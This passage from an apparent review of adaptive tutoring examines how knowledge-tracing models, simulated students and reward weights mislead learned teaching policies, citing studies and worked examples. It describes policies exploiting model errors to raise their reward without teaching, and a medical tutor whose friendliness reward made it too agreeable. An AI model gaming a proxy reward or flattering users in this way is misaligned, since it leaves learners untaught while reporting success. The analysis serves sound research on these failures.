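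Such values are common in real data. In *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies*, Rollinson and Brunskill fitted BKT to the answers of 3,292 algebra students, and the fitted guess or slip rate was above 0.5 for 283 of 501 skills. The fitting procedure can also add errors. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro note that the usual algorithm may settle on parameters that are only locally optimal, and they propose limits on the values it may return.

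### Exercises under the wrong skill label

Knowledge tracing also depends on each exercise having the right skill label. Badran and Preisach give the example of a label "addition" that covers both single digits and decimals. Ruth's course might put both 1/5 + 2/5 and 1/2 + 1/3 under "adding fractions". Three right answers to the first kind raise the estimate above 0.95, and the system gets credit for the whole skill without ever giving her fractions with different denominators. A label that is too broad therefore skews the reward towards the easiest exercises it covers.

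*MERIT* (2026), which uses a language model to predict students' answers from similar past cases, gives an example of this. A student had answered five exercises in a row correctly, all at the lowest difficulty, and the streak led the comparison model to a wrong prediction. *MERIT*'s instructions to the language model warn against this "momentum bias", explaining that a streak on easy exercises is not enough reason to predict success on a hard one.

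Labels can also be too narrow. Ozyurt and colleagues mention "interpreting a bar chart" and "reading information from a bar graph", which describe one skill in different words. Suppose a student has learned the skill under the first label but still has an estimate of 0.40 under the second. With the parameters above, one exercise under the second label raises that estimate by 0.31 on average, five times the increase the model predicts. The exercise teaches the student nothing, but the system receives a second reward for the same learning.

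Ozyurt and colleagues found that the existing labels in their data were often noisy and had a language model write new ones. Badran and Preisach's neural network learned extra labels that improved BKT's predictions, but nobody can tell from a learned label what it stands for, so a teacher cannot easily check it.

### Forgetting that logs barely record

Standard BKT leaves out forgetting, so three addition exercises this afternoon raise Ruth's estimate exactly as much as one a week for three weeks, although the weekly schedule would probably teach her more. Spacing therefore adds nothing to the reward, and review adds little.

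Adding a forgetting rate to the model helps only if designers can find the right rate. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) tried to estimate a rate for each of 39 topics from the answers of 25,000 students on the Junyi learning platform. Harder topics tended to have higher estimated forgetting rates, with a rank correlation of 0.83, which made the result look convincing at first.

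The researchers then tested their result by shuffling the order of each student's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting. The correlation between the topics' fitted forgetting rates and their difficulty barely changed. A single forgetting rate for all topics also predicted answers just as well as 39 separate ones. Finally, they kept the students' real practice schedule but simulated the answers, giving every topic the same forgetting rate. The fitted rates still differed between topics and still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

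Under steady practice, the model's predicted success rate settles at a level where learning and forgetting balance. Fitting the model to a low success rate can therefore raise the estimated forgetting rate, even if students aren't forgetting. A scheduler using these estimates would send students back to the hardest topics, which may not be the ones they forget fastest.

The students did forget. Within topics, accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than 30 days. But only 2.4% of the answers followed a gap of a day or more, too few to affect the fit much. Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend planning the data collection instead, with scheduled breaks and periods of practice on one topic at a time. In simulations with such a schedule, the fitted rates had a correlation of 0.40 with the true ones after allowing for difficulty, though the researchers had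 chosen settings that made forgetting easy to detect.

### Neural estimates that move the wrong way

With sensible parameters, BKT at least gives a higher skill estimate after a right answer than after a wrong one. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) does not guarantee this. In 2018, Yeung and Yeung reported that DKT's estimate of a skill can fall after a correct answer and rise after a wrong one. When the reward is the change in the estimate, such a fall penalises the system for a correct answer, and the system may learn to choose exercises that students get wrong.

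A model's predicted chance of a right answer can fall after a student succeeds and still be accurate. Suppose the software that produced the training logs gave a harder exercise after every right answer. Students who had just succeeded would be less likely to get the next exercise right, and a network trained to predict the next answer would reproduce this. But as an estimate of what the student knows, the prediction would move in the wrong direction.

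Yeung and Yeung trained their model with penalties for failing to reproduce the answer the student had just given and for large jumps in its predictions from one step to the next. Badran and Preisach used the same technique to steady their simulated students. Penalising jumps is a problem when the reward is estimated skill gain, because it shrinks real gains along with false ones.

*Extracting Causal Relations in Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2025) tested a trained network on a simulated student who had solved one exercise on adding and subtracting decimals. The three skills that the network then rated highest differed from its top three after a hundred right answers in a row. The order settled after three right answers, but real students usually answer only a few questions on each skill. A system that calculates its reward after every exercise would therefore base much of that reward on estimates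 that had not yet settled.

*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds simple rules to a neural network. Two right answers in a row count as evidence of mastery and three wrong ones as evidence against it, and training decides how much weight each rule gets. On sixth-grade mathematics data, this version had the lowest rate of updates in the wrong direction and an AUC, a common measure of accuracy, of up to 0.90, compared with about 0.80 for ordinary DKT. However, the test set contained only 30 students. The rules also do not correct for guessing, since two lucky answers in a row still trigger the mastery rule.

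### Data from the old policy

An earlier policy shapes the data not only by giving a harder exercise after each right answer, but also by deciding which students stay in the data. Suppose 50 students know a skill and get 90% right, while 50 others improve from 20% on the first exercise to 50% on the fourth. The old system lets the first group move on after three exercises, so only the second group does the fourth. Average success falls from 55% on the first exercise to 50% on the fourth, even though no student got worse.

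Fitting the model to each student's whole sequence can account for some students leaving, but only if the model correctly describes both those who left and those who stayed. A model with a single learning rate for everyone may not. If the fitted rate is too low, the reward undervalues further practice for the students who still need it.

An old policy can also make it impossible to separate the effects of two activities. If the previous software always showed a video before the first addition exercise, the logs contain no data on what students learn from the exercise without the video. The model's estimate for the exercise therefore includes the effect of the video. A new policy that drops the video to save time will still be rewarded for the full estimated gain, at least until later answers lower the estimates.

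### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Researchers mostly judge knowledge-tracing models by how well they predict the next answer. Checks against final tests or learning gains are much less common, according to *Going Beyond Better Data Prediction to Create Explanatory Models of Educational Data* (2017). The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

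A model can get a good AUC without containing any information about students. Suppose half the exercises on a platform are easy and half are hard, and students get 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. A model that predicts 0.9 for every easy exercise and 0.4 for every hard one has an AUC of 0.77. That is higher than BKT gets on many real datasets, but the model's predictions are the same for every student and never change. Its estimated gain from any activity is zero, so an adaptive system cannot use it to choose between activities.

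Choosing an activity requires an estimate of how much it would change the student's skill, and this change has little effect on the AUC. In one of Kostanian and Beklaryan's simulations, the AUC differed by 0.0005 between a model with the true forgetting rates and one with the same rates assigned to the wrong topics.

Beck and Chang found that two versions of BKT with similar accuracy could give very different estimates of learning. They fitted both to the reading of 360 children, treating each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. The first version pulled each word's parameters towards values that the researchers considered plausible, while the second only started the fit from average values found in an earlier experiment. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.614 for the second. The first implied that a child would need 15 encounters with the word "twist" to master it, while the second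 implied 22,313. For about a quarter of the words, the second version had a learning rate of 0.002 or less. A system that used these estimates to pick words by expected gain would hardly ever choose those words, however useful they were.

Rollinson and Brunskill tested the same point on decisions about when to stop practising a skill. They compared BKT with two models that predict success from a student's practice record. The performance factor model counts right and wrong answers separately, while the additive factor model uses only the number of exercises. The same rule was applied to all three models, ending practice once there was a 95% chance that another answer would change the predicted success rate by less than one percentage point.

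| | BKT | Performance factors | Additive factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction error | 0.353–0.366 | 0.364–0.369 | 0.368–0.374 |
| Skills on which practice stops before it starts | 6% | 26% | 59% |

The models' errors are nearly the same, but one model would skip most of the algebra course and another would skip almost none of it. For a skill involving plotting points on a number line, BKT required 7 exercises and the performance factor model required about 21. For a skill involving compound inequalities, BKT required 11 and the performance factor model required none.

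These figures come from the models' own predictions for an average student, so they show that the models differ but not which one is right. Rollinson and Brunskill suggest stopping students after different numbers of exercises and testing them before and after, but acknowledge that such a trial would need many students and could harm some of them.

### One model for every student

When Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced knowledge tracing, they noticed that their model underestimated students who made few errors and overestimated those who made many. As a result, the first group got more practice than they needed, while the second got too little and did worse on the test than predicted.

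Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, measured this effect with simulated students. Half had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each exercise, and half had a 30% chance. A single BKT model fitted to both groups had a learning rate of about 10%. When the model's estimate that a student knew the skill passed 0.95, 5.5% of the slow learners still did not know it, compared with 0.3% of the fast ones. With a separate, correct model for each group, the figures were 3.0% for slow learners and 2.0% for fast ones. The common rule of stopping after three right answers in a row did worse than the shared model, leaving 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast ones without the skill.

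Separate models for slow and fast learners stopped helping when the simulated students learned a little from each exercise, while BKT still modeled learning as a single step. When the shared model classed students as having mastered the skill, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next exercise right and fast learners a 60% chance. With a BKT model for each group, the chances were 45% and 56%. Fitting BKT to the gradual improvement gave slip rates above 0.4, so a student who got barely half the exercises right could be classed as having mastered the skill.

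Tracing with the additive factor model, fitted afresh to each student's answers, closed the gap, with both groups at about 96%. But when the researchers applied it to students who did learn all at once, the slow learners did about 19 unnecessary exercises each, compared with 5 under the shared BKT model.

A sixfold difference in learning rate may be unrealistic. Scott H. Young (2024) describes a study in which strong and weak students improved at nearly the same rate and differed mainly in what they knew at the start. With equal prior knowledge, the slower students needed only about one more practice opportunity than the faster ones.

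However, a shared starting estimate produces the same kind of error. Suppose a model starts every student at 0.40, but 10% of one class and 70% of another already know the skill. After two right answers, the model's estimate is 0.945 for a student in either class. With the correct starting estimates, it would be 0.78 in the first class and 0.98 in the second. The average reward from the first exercise is −0.07 in the first class and +0.19 in the second, so the system receives a higher reward for teaching the class that already knew more. The model also overestimates the skill of students in the first class, so a few lucky answers can end their practice too early.

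Data from real classrooms show a smaller error in the same direction. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied 8,549 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutor. They classed the quarter with the lowest estimated reading ability as weaker readers.

| First answers right, 2021–22 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
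| Weaker readers | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Other students | 75.2% | 77.6% |

The typical error was about the same size in both groups, so an overall accuracy score would not have shown that the errors were in opposite directions. Stinar and colleagues suspect that reading acts as an unlabelled skill, and suggest labelling it in exercises with a lot of text. Without that label, a wrong answer caused by a hard sentence lowers the estimate of the student's mathematical skill. A policy that takes reading ability into account could then raise its reward by giving weaker readers fewer word problems, whether or not they need the practice.

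### Whether richer evidence helps

Designers can reply that these errors come from looking only at whether answers are right or wrong. Response times, edits to a program and conversations with a tutor also contain clues about what a student knows.

Response time could help separate many guesses from real knowledge. Suppose students who know a skill answer a true-false question within five seconds 20% of the time, and students who guess do so 60% of the time. If the model uses the correct guess rate, a right answer raises the estimated probability that a student knows the skill from 0.40 to 0.55, before any assumed learning. If the model also uses response time, a slow right answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.71, while a quick one lowers it to 0.29.

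It also adds another rate that can be wrong. Once Ruth is fluent, she will answer most questions within five seconds, and this model will treat those quick answers as guesses. A system that maximises the estimate could then raise it by choosing exercises that take longer to read.

Beck and Chang's third set of parameters resembles those of a reading tutor that listened to children read aloud. Reading aloud gives much richer evidence than a multiple-choice answer, but the speech recogniser often accepted misread words as correct. This put the guess rate at 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.5 of a true-false question.

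More detailed records do not necessarily fix the other errors either. When Kostanian and Beklaryan replaced exercise order with the real times between exercises, the fitted forgetting rates matched the forgetting measured in the data no better (a correlation of 0.49 with real times and 0.50 without).

Dialogue and code usually require a language model to interpret them. Hooshyar and colleagues review an earlier comparison in which a language model, even after extra training on the task, predicted answers less accurately than DKT and often updated its estimates in the wrong direction. They also cite Borchers and Shou (2025), who removed key information about the learner from a language model's input and found that its tutoring responses hardly changed. Neither result rules out a better use of dialogue, but both suggest that a language model may make little use of the evidence it is given.

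The best support for the reply comes from the Python course in Taipei, whose system used students' code as well as their results and raised scores on a written exam. But the trial compared the whole system with a fixed sequence, so it does not show how much using the code contributed. To find out, researchers would need to run the same system with and without the code data and compare how well each version's estimates predict scores on a delayed test.

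## Training policies on simulated students

A reinforcement-learning policy may need tens of thousands of practice sessions before it chooses well, and few designers can get that many from real students. Many therefore train the policy on simulated students, models that answer in place of real students. Often the same model also calculates the reward, so its errors affect both what the policy learns and how good it appears.

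### From logs to a trained policy

The usual set-up has four steps:

1. Designers fit a knowledge-tracing model to the logs of earlier students.
2. They run the model as a student. With BKT, the program first draws at random whether the student knows the skill. For each exercise it then draws a right or wrong answer from the guess and slip rates, and draws whether the student has just learned the skill.
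3. They train a policy on these students. The policy picks an exercise, the simulated student answers, the program calculates the reward, and the policy adjusts. The reward may come after every exercise or, as in Liu and colleagues' design, only at the end of the session.
4. They run the finished policy on new simulated students from the same model and compare its average reward with that of a random or fixed order.

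*Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* (Zainal Azhar, Segal and Gal) uses EdNet, a public set of logs from 784,309 people preparing for an English test on the South Korean platform Santa. Its model describes a learner by features such as the share of right answers so far and the number of steps since the learner last saw a topic. Transition probabilities are calculated by counting. For example, if 300 of 1,000 learners in one state moved to another particular state after a listening question, the probability of that move is 0.3.

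The program then chooses which features to include. It adds them one at a time, each time keeping the feature whose model predicts the highest expected reward for its own best policy. This can favour a model whose predicted reward is high because the model is wrong. Zainal Azhar and colleagues therefore added other checks, including one that reweights the records of real learners.

### Why a good score proves little

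Suppose a platform offered an animated fractions exercise in the same week that teachers covered fractions. Students improved quickly that week, so the exercise has a learning rate of 0.30 in the fitted model, although its real rate is 0.05. A plain exercise has a rate of 0.10 both in the model and in reality. At the start, 40% of students know the skill.

| After five exercises of one kind | Animated | Plain |
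|---|---|---|
| Simulated students who know the skill | 90% | 65% |
| Real students who know the skill | 54% | 65% |

A policy trained on the model learns to assign the animated exercise. When the designers score the policy on the same model, it beats the plain exercise by 25 percentage points, but with real students it would do 11 points worse. Testing it on a million more simulated students would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

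Training also steers the policy toward such errors, because the policy comes to favor activities whose learning rates the model overestimates. Mandel and colleagues showed that a policy's expected reward under a fitted model is a biased estimate of its actual reward, and that the bias may not disappear with more logged data.

BKT also leaves out boredom, copying and quitting, so a policy can raise its reward by assigning a simulated student sixty exercises in one sitting. A neural network's predictions are least reliable for sequences unlike those in the logs it was trained on, and a policy in training tries many such sequences.

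### What happened when policies met students

In 2019, Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed experiments that compared a policy learned from student data with some other way of ordering activities. They found 41 such experiments in 34 papers. In most of these, researchers first fitted a model of learning and then derived the policy from it. In another 19 papers, researchers learned a policy from real data but didn't try it on students, and in at least 23 more they used only simulated data.

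In 21 of the experiments, a learned policy significantly outperformed everything it was compared with. How often this happened depended on what the policy had to sequence.

| What the policy chose | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The next separate fact | A German word to translate | Better than every alternative in 11 of 14 studies |
| The next example of a concept | A number that fits a hidden rule | Better than at least some alternatives in most studies |
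| The type of activity, with the content fixed | A worked example or a problem | Better in 4 of 10 studies, and better only for weaker students in another 4 |
| The next piece of connected content | A topic in a fractions course | Not better than every alternative in any study |

The two remaining studies, on time per problem in an arithmetic tutor and levels completed in Refraction, did not try to maximise learning.

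Vocabulary suits this method because learning one word hardly affects learning the next, so the model can treat each word separately, and because psychologists have studied for over a century how people forget such material. The models that included forgetting did well. Both of the vocabulary-type studies that found no difference used models that left out forgetting. In the one study where a learned policy did significantly worse, it was compared with another adaptive scheduler, which was built on a more detailed theory of memory but not fitted to data.

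Connected content is much harder to model. A student's readiness to add fractions may depend on everything the student has done so far, and estimating all those dependencies takes a lot of data. Most of these studies also taught school mathematics, which the students were presumably learning in class at the same time. Across all subjects, only 3 of the 15 classroom studies found a significant advantage for the learned policy, and 4 more found one for weaker students only.

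The choice of baseline also affected the results. Among studies that found an advantage, overall or for weaker students, 71% had compared the policy only with random order or with other learned policies that nobody had shown to work, versus 35% of the remaining studies. A few researchers used a baseline that chose the activities with the lowest expected reward. Outperforming it shows that the order of activities matters, but a teacher's ordinary lesson plan might have outperformed that baseline too.

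### Two experiments with a fractions tutor

Two disappointing experiments by the same team prompted the review. Their tutor taught fourth- and fifth-graders to name, compare and add fractions through 155 activities. To collect training data, the researchers had more than 1,000 students take a test, use the tutor for several sessions and take the same test again. The first 26 activities followed a sensible order with some random choices, and the rest came in random order.

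The team derived adaptive policies from these records and simulated how well they would work, using a single student model and assuming that every student would do 40 activities. The adaptive policies did better in simulation. In the first experiment, more than 300 students each worked under one of five policies, and final test scores did not differ significantly between the policies.

One reason may have been how long the problems took. The simulation had given every policy the same number of problems, 40. The simplest policy cycled through the three topics and gave only ordinary practice problems, which were quick, so its students completed about 48 on average, while students under the other policies completed 28 or fewer.

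The researchers responded with the method described in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017). It tests each policy on several student models, including ones that the designers did not use to derive the policy. The results form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model. Here is an invented case, with predicted test scores out of 16:

| Policy | BKT students | Students who forget | Students who learn gradually |
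|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Policy trained on BKT | 10.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Simple adaptive rule | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.6 |

The simple rule beats the fixed order under all three models, while the advantage of the policy trained on BKT appears to depend on BKT being right. A designer who looked only at the first column would choose the BKT-trained policy. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* applied the method to data from the fractions tutor and from an earlier concept-learning experiment, and found that it could identify a policy likely to disappoint as well as one likely to succeed.

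For the second experiment, the team used the matrix to find a new policy. This policy ordered problems by how long earlier students had taken, shortest first, and skipped any problem whose skills all had BKT estimates above 0.90. The team fitted their models separately to the two earlier sets of data and drew the time for each problem from past records. The new policy's predicted advantage over the simple one from the first experiment ranged from 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16, depending on the model, and was at least one point in most models.

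The experiment had 220 students.

| | Simple policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Final test, out of 16 | 8.12 | 7.97 |
| Improvement since the first test | 1.32 | 1.55 |

The new policy's students scored slightly lower and improved slightly more, and the difference in improvement was not significant.

The team found two likely causes. First, these students differed from the earlier ones, and models fitted to one school district predicted a much smaller advantage. Second, and more seriously, earlier students had often solved the "quick" problems fast because they reached them after a lot of practice. Students took much longer over those problems when the new policy put them first.

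All the models in the matrix used times from the same records, so they all had this error. Testing a policy on several student models protects against an error in one of them, but not against an assumption they all share.

### The Python course in Taipei

The best result for a policy planned with a student model comes from the Taipei Python course, where Chung and colleagues' planner chose the difficulty of each student's next problem. It raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 standard deviations over a fixed sequence, with averages of about 35.5 and 31.8 out of 100. The confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.28 standard deviations. The analysis also leaves out, with good reason, 154 final-year students whose course started early and ran for its first month without the planner. With them included, the estimate falls to 0.11 and is no longer significant at the usual level, so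 the result is less secure than it first appears.

The planner's student model differs from BKT. Knowledge is a continuous quantity, measured by the number of serious attempts a student is expected to need. Resubmissions that change only the formatting do not count. If *e* is the expected number now, then after a problem of difficulty *d* it becomes

*e*′ = *c* + (*e* − *c*) × exp(−*s*(1.2 + *d*))

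where *c* is the level the student will eventually reach, *s* is the student's learning speed, and *d* runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. A student with *e* = 6, *c* = 2 and *s* = 0.2 moves to 5.1 expected attempts after an easy problem and to 3.7 after a very hard one.

The planner is not given *c*, *s* or the starting level. It keeps many candidate combinations of these values, taken from earlier students, and gives more weight to those that fit the new student's attempts. Before each problem, it simulates the next ten steps 50 times for each difficulty level and picks the one with the highest average reward.

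Chung and colleagues' detailed formula rewards matching a problem's difficulty to the student's estimated skill, which is narrower than their summary description of choosing the sequence with the best performance. A problem earns 1 for an exact match and 0.25 less for each level it is off. The planner was therefore not rewarded for estimated skill gain. A rule based on teaching experience set the right difficulty, and the model estimated each student's skill.

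This simulation had a loophole too. In its formula, a very hard problem moves every student, even a complete beginner, forward 3.5 times as fast as an easy one. After four very hard problems, even the slowest simulated student counts as ready for more of them. When the researchers trained a neural-network policy on the simulated students with the same reward, it learned to assign the hardest level every time. Leaving aside a penalty on the first problem, this would earn between 0.85 and 0.95 per problem over a 15-problem module, compared with the planner's average of 0.94.

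The course's pilot provided no evidence that always choosing hard problems would help beginners. The team penalised the neural network for starting with problems that were too hard, and used the planner in the trial.

On the simulated students, the planner earned 0.94 per problem and the fixed sequence earned 0.58. This comparison is circular because it assumes that the model of learning and the difficulty rule are both right, so Chung and colleagues treat the trial as their main test.

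### What made the planner work

The course had several features that the 2019 review associated with success. The planner had only four options, the order of topics was fixed, and more than half the students were new or nearly new to Python. Each module also required a minimum number of harder problems, which limited how far a bad estimate could skew the planner's choices.

Richer evidence may also have helped, although the trial did not test its effect separately. The number of serious attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of attempts.

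Chung and colleagues credit the gain mainly to extra effort, about 77 more attempts per student. Their mediation analysis combines two regressions, one estimating how much the planner raised the number of attempts and the other estimating how exam scores vary with attempts among students in the same group. Each extra attempt was associated with an exam score about 0.002 standard deviations higher, so 77 more attempts would account for about 0.15 standard deviations, the whole effect. An analysis of time spent gave a similar result.

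Random assignment supports only the first of these regressions. Students who made more attempts may have been more determined, and determination may have raised their scores in other ways. The researchers adjusted for background and stated motivation, then calculated how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to cancel the result. A correlation of about 0.3 between the unexplained parts of effort and exam score would be enough, and persistence or interest in programming could plausibly produce it.

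Difficulty is even harder to separate from effort, because the planner assigned harder problems on average, and harder problems take more time and more attempts. The extra attempts may partly reflect the harder problems rather than greater engagement. The researchers try to rule this out by citing the pilot, in which average difficulty had no significant relation to exam scores. But the pilot was so small that it could easily have missed a large effect.

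A third group could settle the question. Each of its students would get the sequence the planner chose for another student, so the problems would be just as hard but not matched to the student. If this group did as well as the planner's group, harder problems would explain the gain.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

Testing every idea in a five-month trial is too expensive. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data collected under an old one. The most direct method, importance sampling, needs no model of the student. It gives more weight to students who happened to get the activities the new policy would choose.

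Suppose the old policy made two choices for each student, picking a video or an exercise at random each time. The new policy always shows the video first and then the exercise. Eight students have taken a test marked out of 10.

| Activities | Test scores | Probability under old policy | Probability under new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, video | 3, 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Video, exercise | 6, 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
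| Exercise, video | 5, 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise, exercise | 4, 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is the new probability divided by the old one. The estimate is the average of weight times score over all eight students, (4 × 6 + 4 × 8) / 8, or 7. The plain average of the scores is 5.1. For a longer sequence, the weight is the product of these ratios over all the decisions:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*R*<sub>i</sub>, with *w*<sub>i</sub> = ∏ π<sub>new</sub>(*a*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a*)

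where *R*<sub>i</sub> is student *i*'s result and *a* is each activity the student was given.

Over many repetitions, the estimate is right on average, however students learn, but any single estimate can be far off. If only one of the eight students had by chance received the video followed by the exercise, and had scored 7, the estimate would have been 3.5. With three such students averaging 7, it would have been 10.5 on a test marked out of 10. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students keeps the estimate within the scale, but it introduces some bias and cannot make up for missing students.

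The number of students who match a given sequence falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. With ten choices between two activities, only one student in 1,024 will match on average. Among 1,000 students, there is a 38% chance that nobody matches, and the estimate is then 0. In the random phase of the fractions tutor, 130 activities could come first and 129 second, giving 16,770 possible pairs. The thousand or so students in the data could not cover most of those pairs, let alone the possible sequences for a whole course.

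The method therefore suits short sequences with few options. Mandel and colleagues used it to choose a policy for Refraction that made only six choices per player. It also works well in the CK-12 tutor, where each choice of help was a separate decision and the data were plentiful.

The old policy must also have tried the activities that the new one would choose, and the designers need to know how likely it was to choose each one. Zainal Azhar and colleagues faced both problems with EdNet. Learners on Santa chose much of their own material, so nobody had set the probabilities, and free accounts gave access to only two of the seven parts of the course. If keen learners chose the hard parts, a reweighted average would count the effect of their keenness as a benefit of those parts.

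Comparing hundreds of policies in this way also tends to select one whose few matching students happened to be strong. Reserving some students' records for the final estimate removes that bias, but leaves even fewer records for both the search and the estimate.

### Language models as students

Importance sampling can only reweight activities that appear in the logs. When an AI tutor writes its own explanations, the logs contain no student responses to them, and an ordinary knowledge-tracing model cannot process their text. Some researchers therefore use language models as simulated students and reward the tutor based on the simulated responses.

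In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students for chess, English writing and mathematics. For chess, they first trained a small language model on 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, then adapted a copy to each of 30 other players using 1,000 of that player's records. They tested the simulated students for fidelity, which is how closely their responses match the real students', and responsiveness, which is how often they correct a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance.

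| Chess | Same move as the real player | Corrects its move after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, told to act as the player | 23% | 72% |
| Maia2, a model of human chess moves | 45% | 27% |

Maia2 cannot take guidance as input, so its 27% is what a student who ignored the tutor would score. In mathematics, StudentSim's answer matched the real student's 64% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5.4's, at 61%.

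The fidelity score compares the simulated student with a real one, and the responsiveness score compares it with the correct answer, which in chess is the move that a chess engine recommends. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so we don't know how the real students would have reacted to it. A responsiveness score of 91% therefore means that the simulated player is easy to teach, but real players may not be.

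This matters when the simulated student supplies the reward. Suppose real players act on one explanation 30% of the time and on another 70% of the time. If the simulated player follows both about 90% of the time, training will barely favor the better explanation.

Yang and colleagues tried the idea in chess. Each training round started from a real player's mistake. The tutor wrote guidance, the simulated player chose a new move, and the tutor's reward depended on how much better the engine rated the new move than the mistake. Two checks could reduce the reward, one for explanations that misdescribed the board and one for those that departed from the intended teaching style. The researchers used the simulated player trained on everyone's records, not the versions adapted to individuals.

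Eight competitive chess players then rated the guidance, without knowing which tutor had written it, and gave 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor | No misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on all three measures, but its reward included the two extra checks and the GPT-5.4 version's did not. The largest improvements were in factual accuracy and fit to the student, which those checks rewarded directly. It led the GPT-5.4 version by 0.23 points on the quality of its guidance. Yang and colleagues argue that the checks belong to the simulated student because they rely on its internal workings, which GPT-5.4 does not expose. Being able to run the checks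 is a practical advantage, but the comparison cannot show how much the simulated player's moves contributed.

No learners took part in this study. Raters judged the explanations, but nobody measured whether players who read them chose better moves later. The reward also resembles one the CK-12 team used, a right answer on the second attempt, and has the same weakness. A tutor can earn it by naming the best move, unless the check on teaching style prevents this.

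Each round ends after the simulated player revises one move, so it has no chance to forget. Yang and colleagues leave learning and forgetting over many sessions to future work. A direct test would have real players practise with each tutor and then solve new positions a week later without help. It would also show whether the guidance that the simulated player followed also taught people something.

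## Constraints, combined rewards and checks in use

Designers who know that their reward is imperfect can add terms to it, restrict which activities the policy may choose, or keep comparing the reward with a test of learning while students use the system.

### Adding terms to the reward

Suppose a system rewarded for engagement can offer Ruth either a racing game with fractions painted on the cars or an ordinary fractions exercise. The game scores 1.0 for engagement and teaches her nothing, while the exercise scores 0.6 and teaches her something. The designers decide to subtract a penalty from the reward for any activity that teaches nothing, and must choose the penalty's weight.

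| Weight of the penalty | Reward for the game | Reward for the exercise | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Game |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Game |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Exercise |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | Exercise |

The choice flips at a weight of 0.4, the difference between the two engagement scores. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.39 changes nothing for Ruth, and neither does raising it from 0.41 to 10. A designer who wants her to play the game now and then, as a break, cannot get that result by adjusting the weight.

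A weight that works today can fail when the course changes. With a weight of 0.5, a new game that scores 1.2 for engagement would earn 0.7 and beat the exercise. The system must also identify which activities teach nothing before it can apply the penalty, and in practice it uses a knowledge-tracing estimate to do so. A second proxy like this helps only if it does not share the errors of the first. If the racing game asks true-false questions, Ruth's lucky guesses raise her estimate and the system does not penalize the game.

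Weights are hard to justify because they set how much one goal is worth relative to another, and nobody knows how many minutes of engagement a given gain in skill is worth. *ReAlign* (2026), on recommenders that combine clicks, watch time, likes and shares, describes its weights as product-level preferences. *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization* (2025) warns that weights based on users' past behaviour cannot guarantee the trade-off that designers want.

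Some designers let a program set the weights. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) searches for weights that raise retention without changing immediate engagement. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) describes a tutor that teaches people to land a quadrotor drone. The tutor adjusts its weights during training to emphasise whichever of its three goals is furthest from being met. In both cases, people still decide which goals to include and how to measure them. A school system could instead fit the weights to delayed-test scores, as a surrogate index does, but it would need those scores first.

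Designers can also refuse to trade one goal against another. *IB-GRPO* (2026), a method for recommending learning paths, keeps the scores for its four objectives separate. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes an AI tutor for medical students whose designers first tried a general reward for educational quality. Rewards that emphasised friendliness could make the tutor too agreeable. The designers then scored three aspects of teaching separately and added a veto, which gives a large negative reward to any reply that leaves a life-threatening mistake uncorrected, however pleasant or helpful the reply seems.

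### Limiting what the policy may choose

A limit removes an activity from the menu, so no engagement score can bring it back. Designers commonly use four kinds.

| Limit | Example in Ruth's course | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | No mixed numbers until her addition estimate reaches 0.70 | The estimate or the map of prerequisites is wrong |
| Mastery rule | Three right answers in a row before the next topic | She guesses, or runs out of lesson time |
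| Difficulty band | Only exercises she has a 50% to 85% chance of getting right | Easy guessing makes a hard question look suitable |
| Expert-approved list | Only activities that a teacher has checked | The list leaves out something that would help her |

All four are easier to explain to a teacher than a weight of 0.5, but they can use up learning time. In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that a three-in-a-row rule kept students on the first exercise 6.7 minutes longer, in a session planned for about 50 minutes. That left less time for later material.

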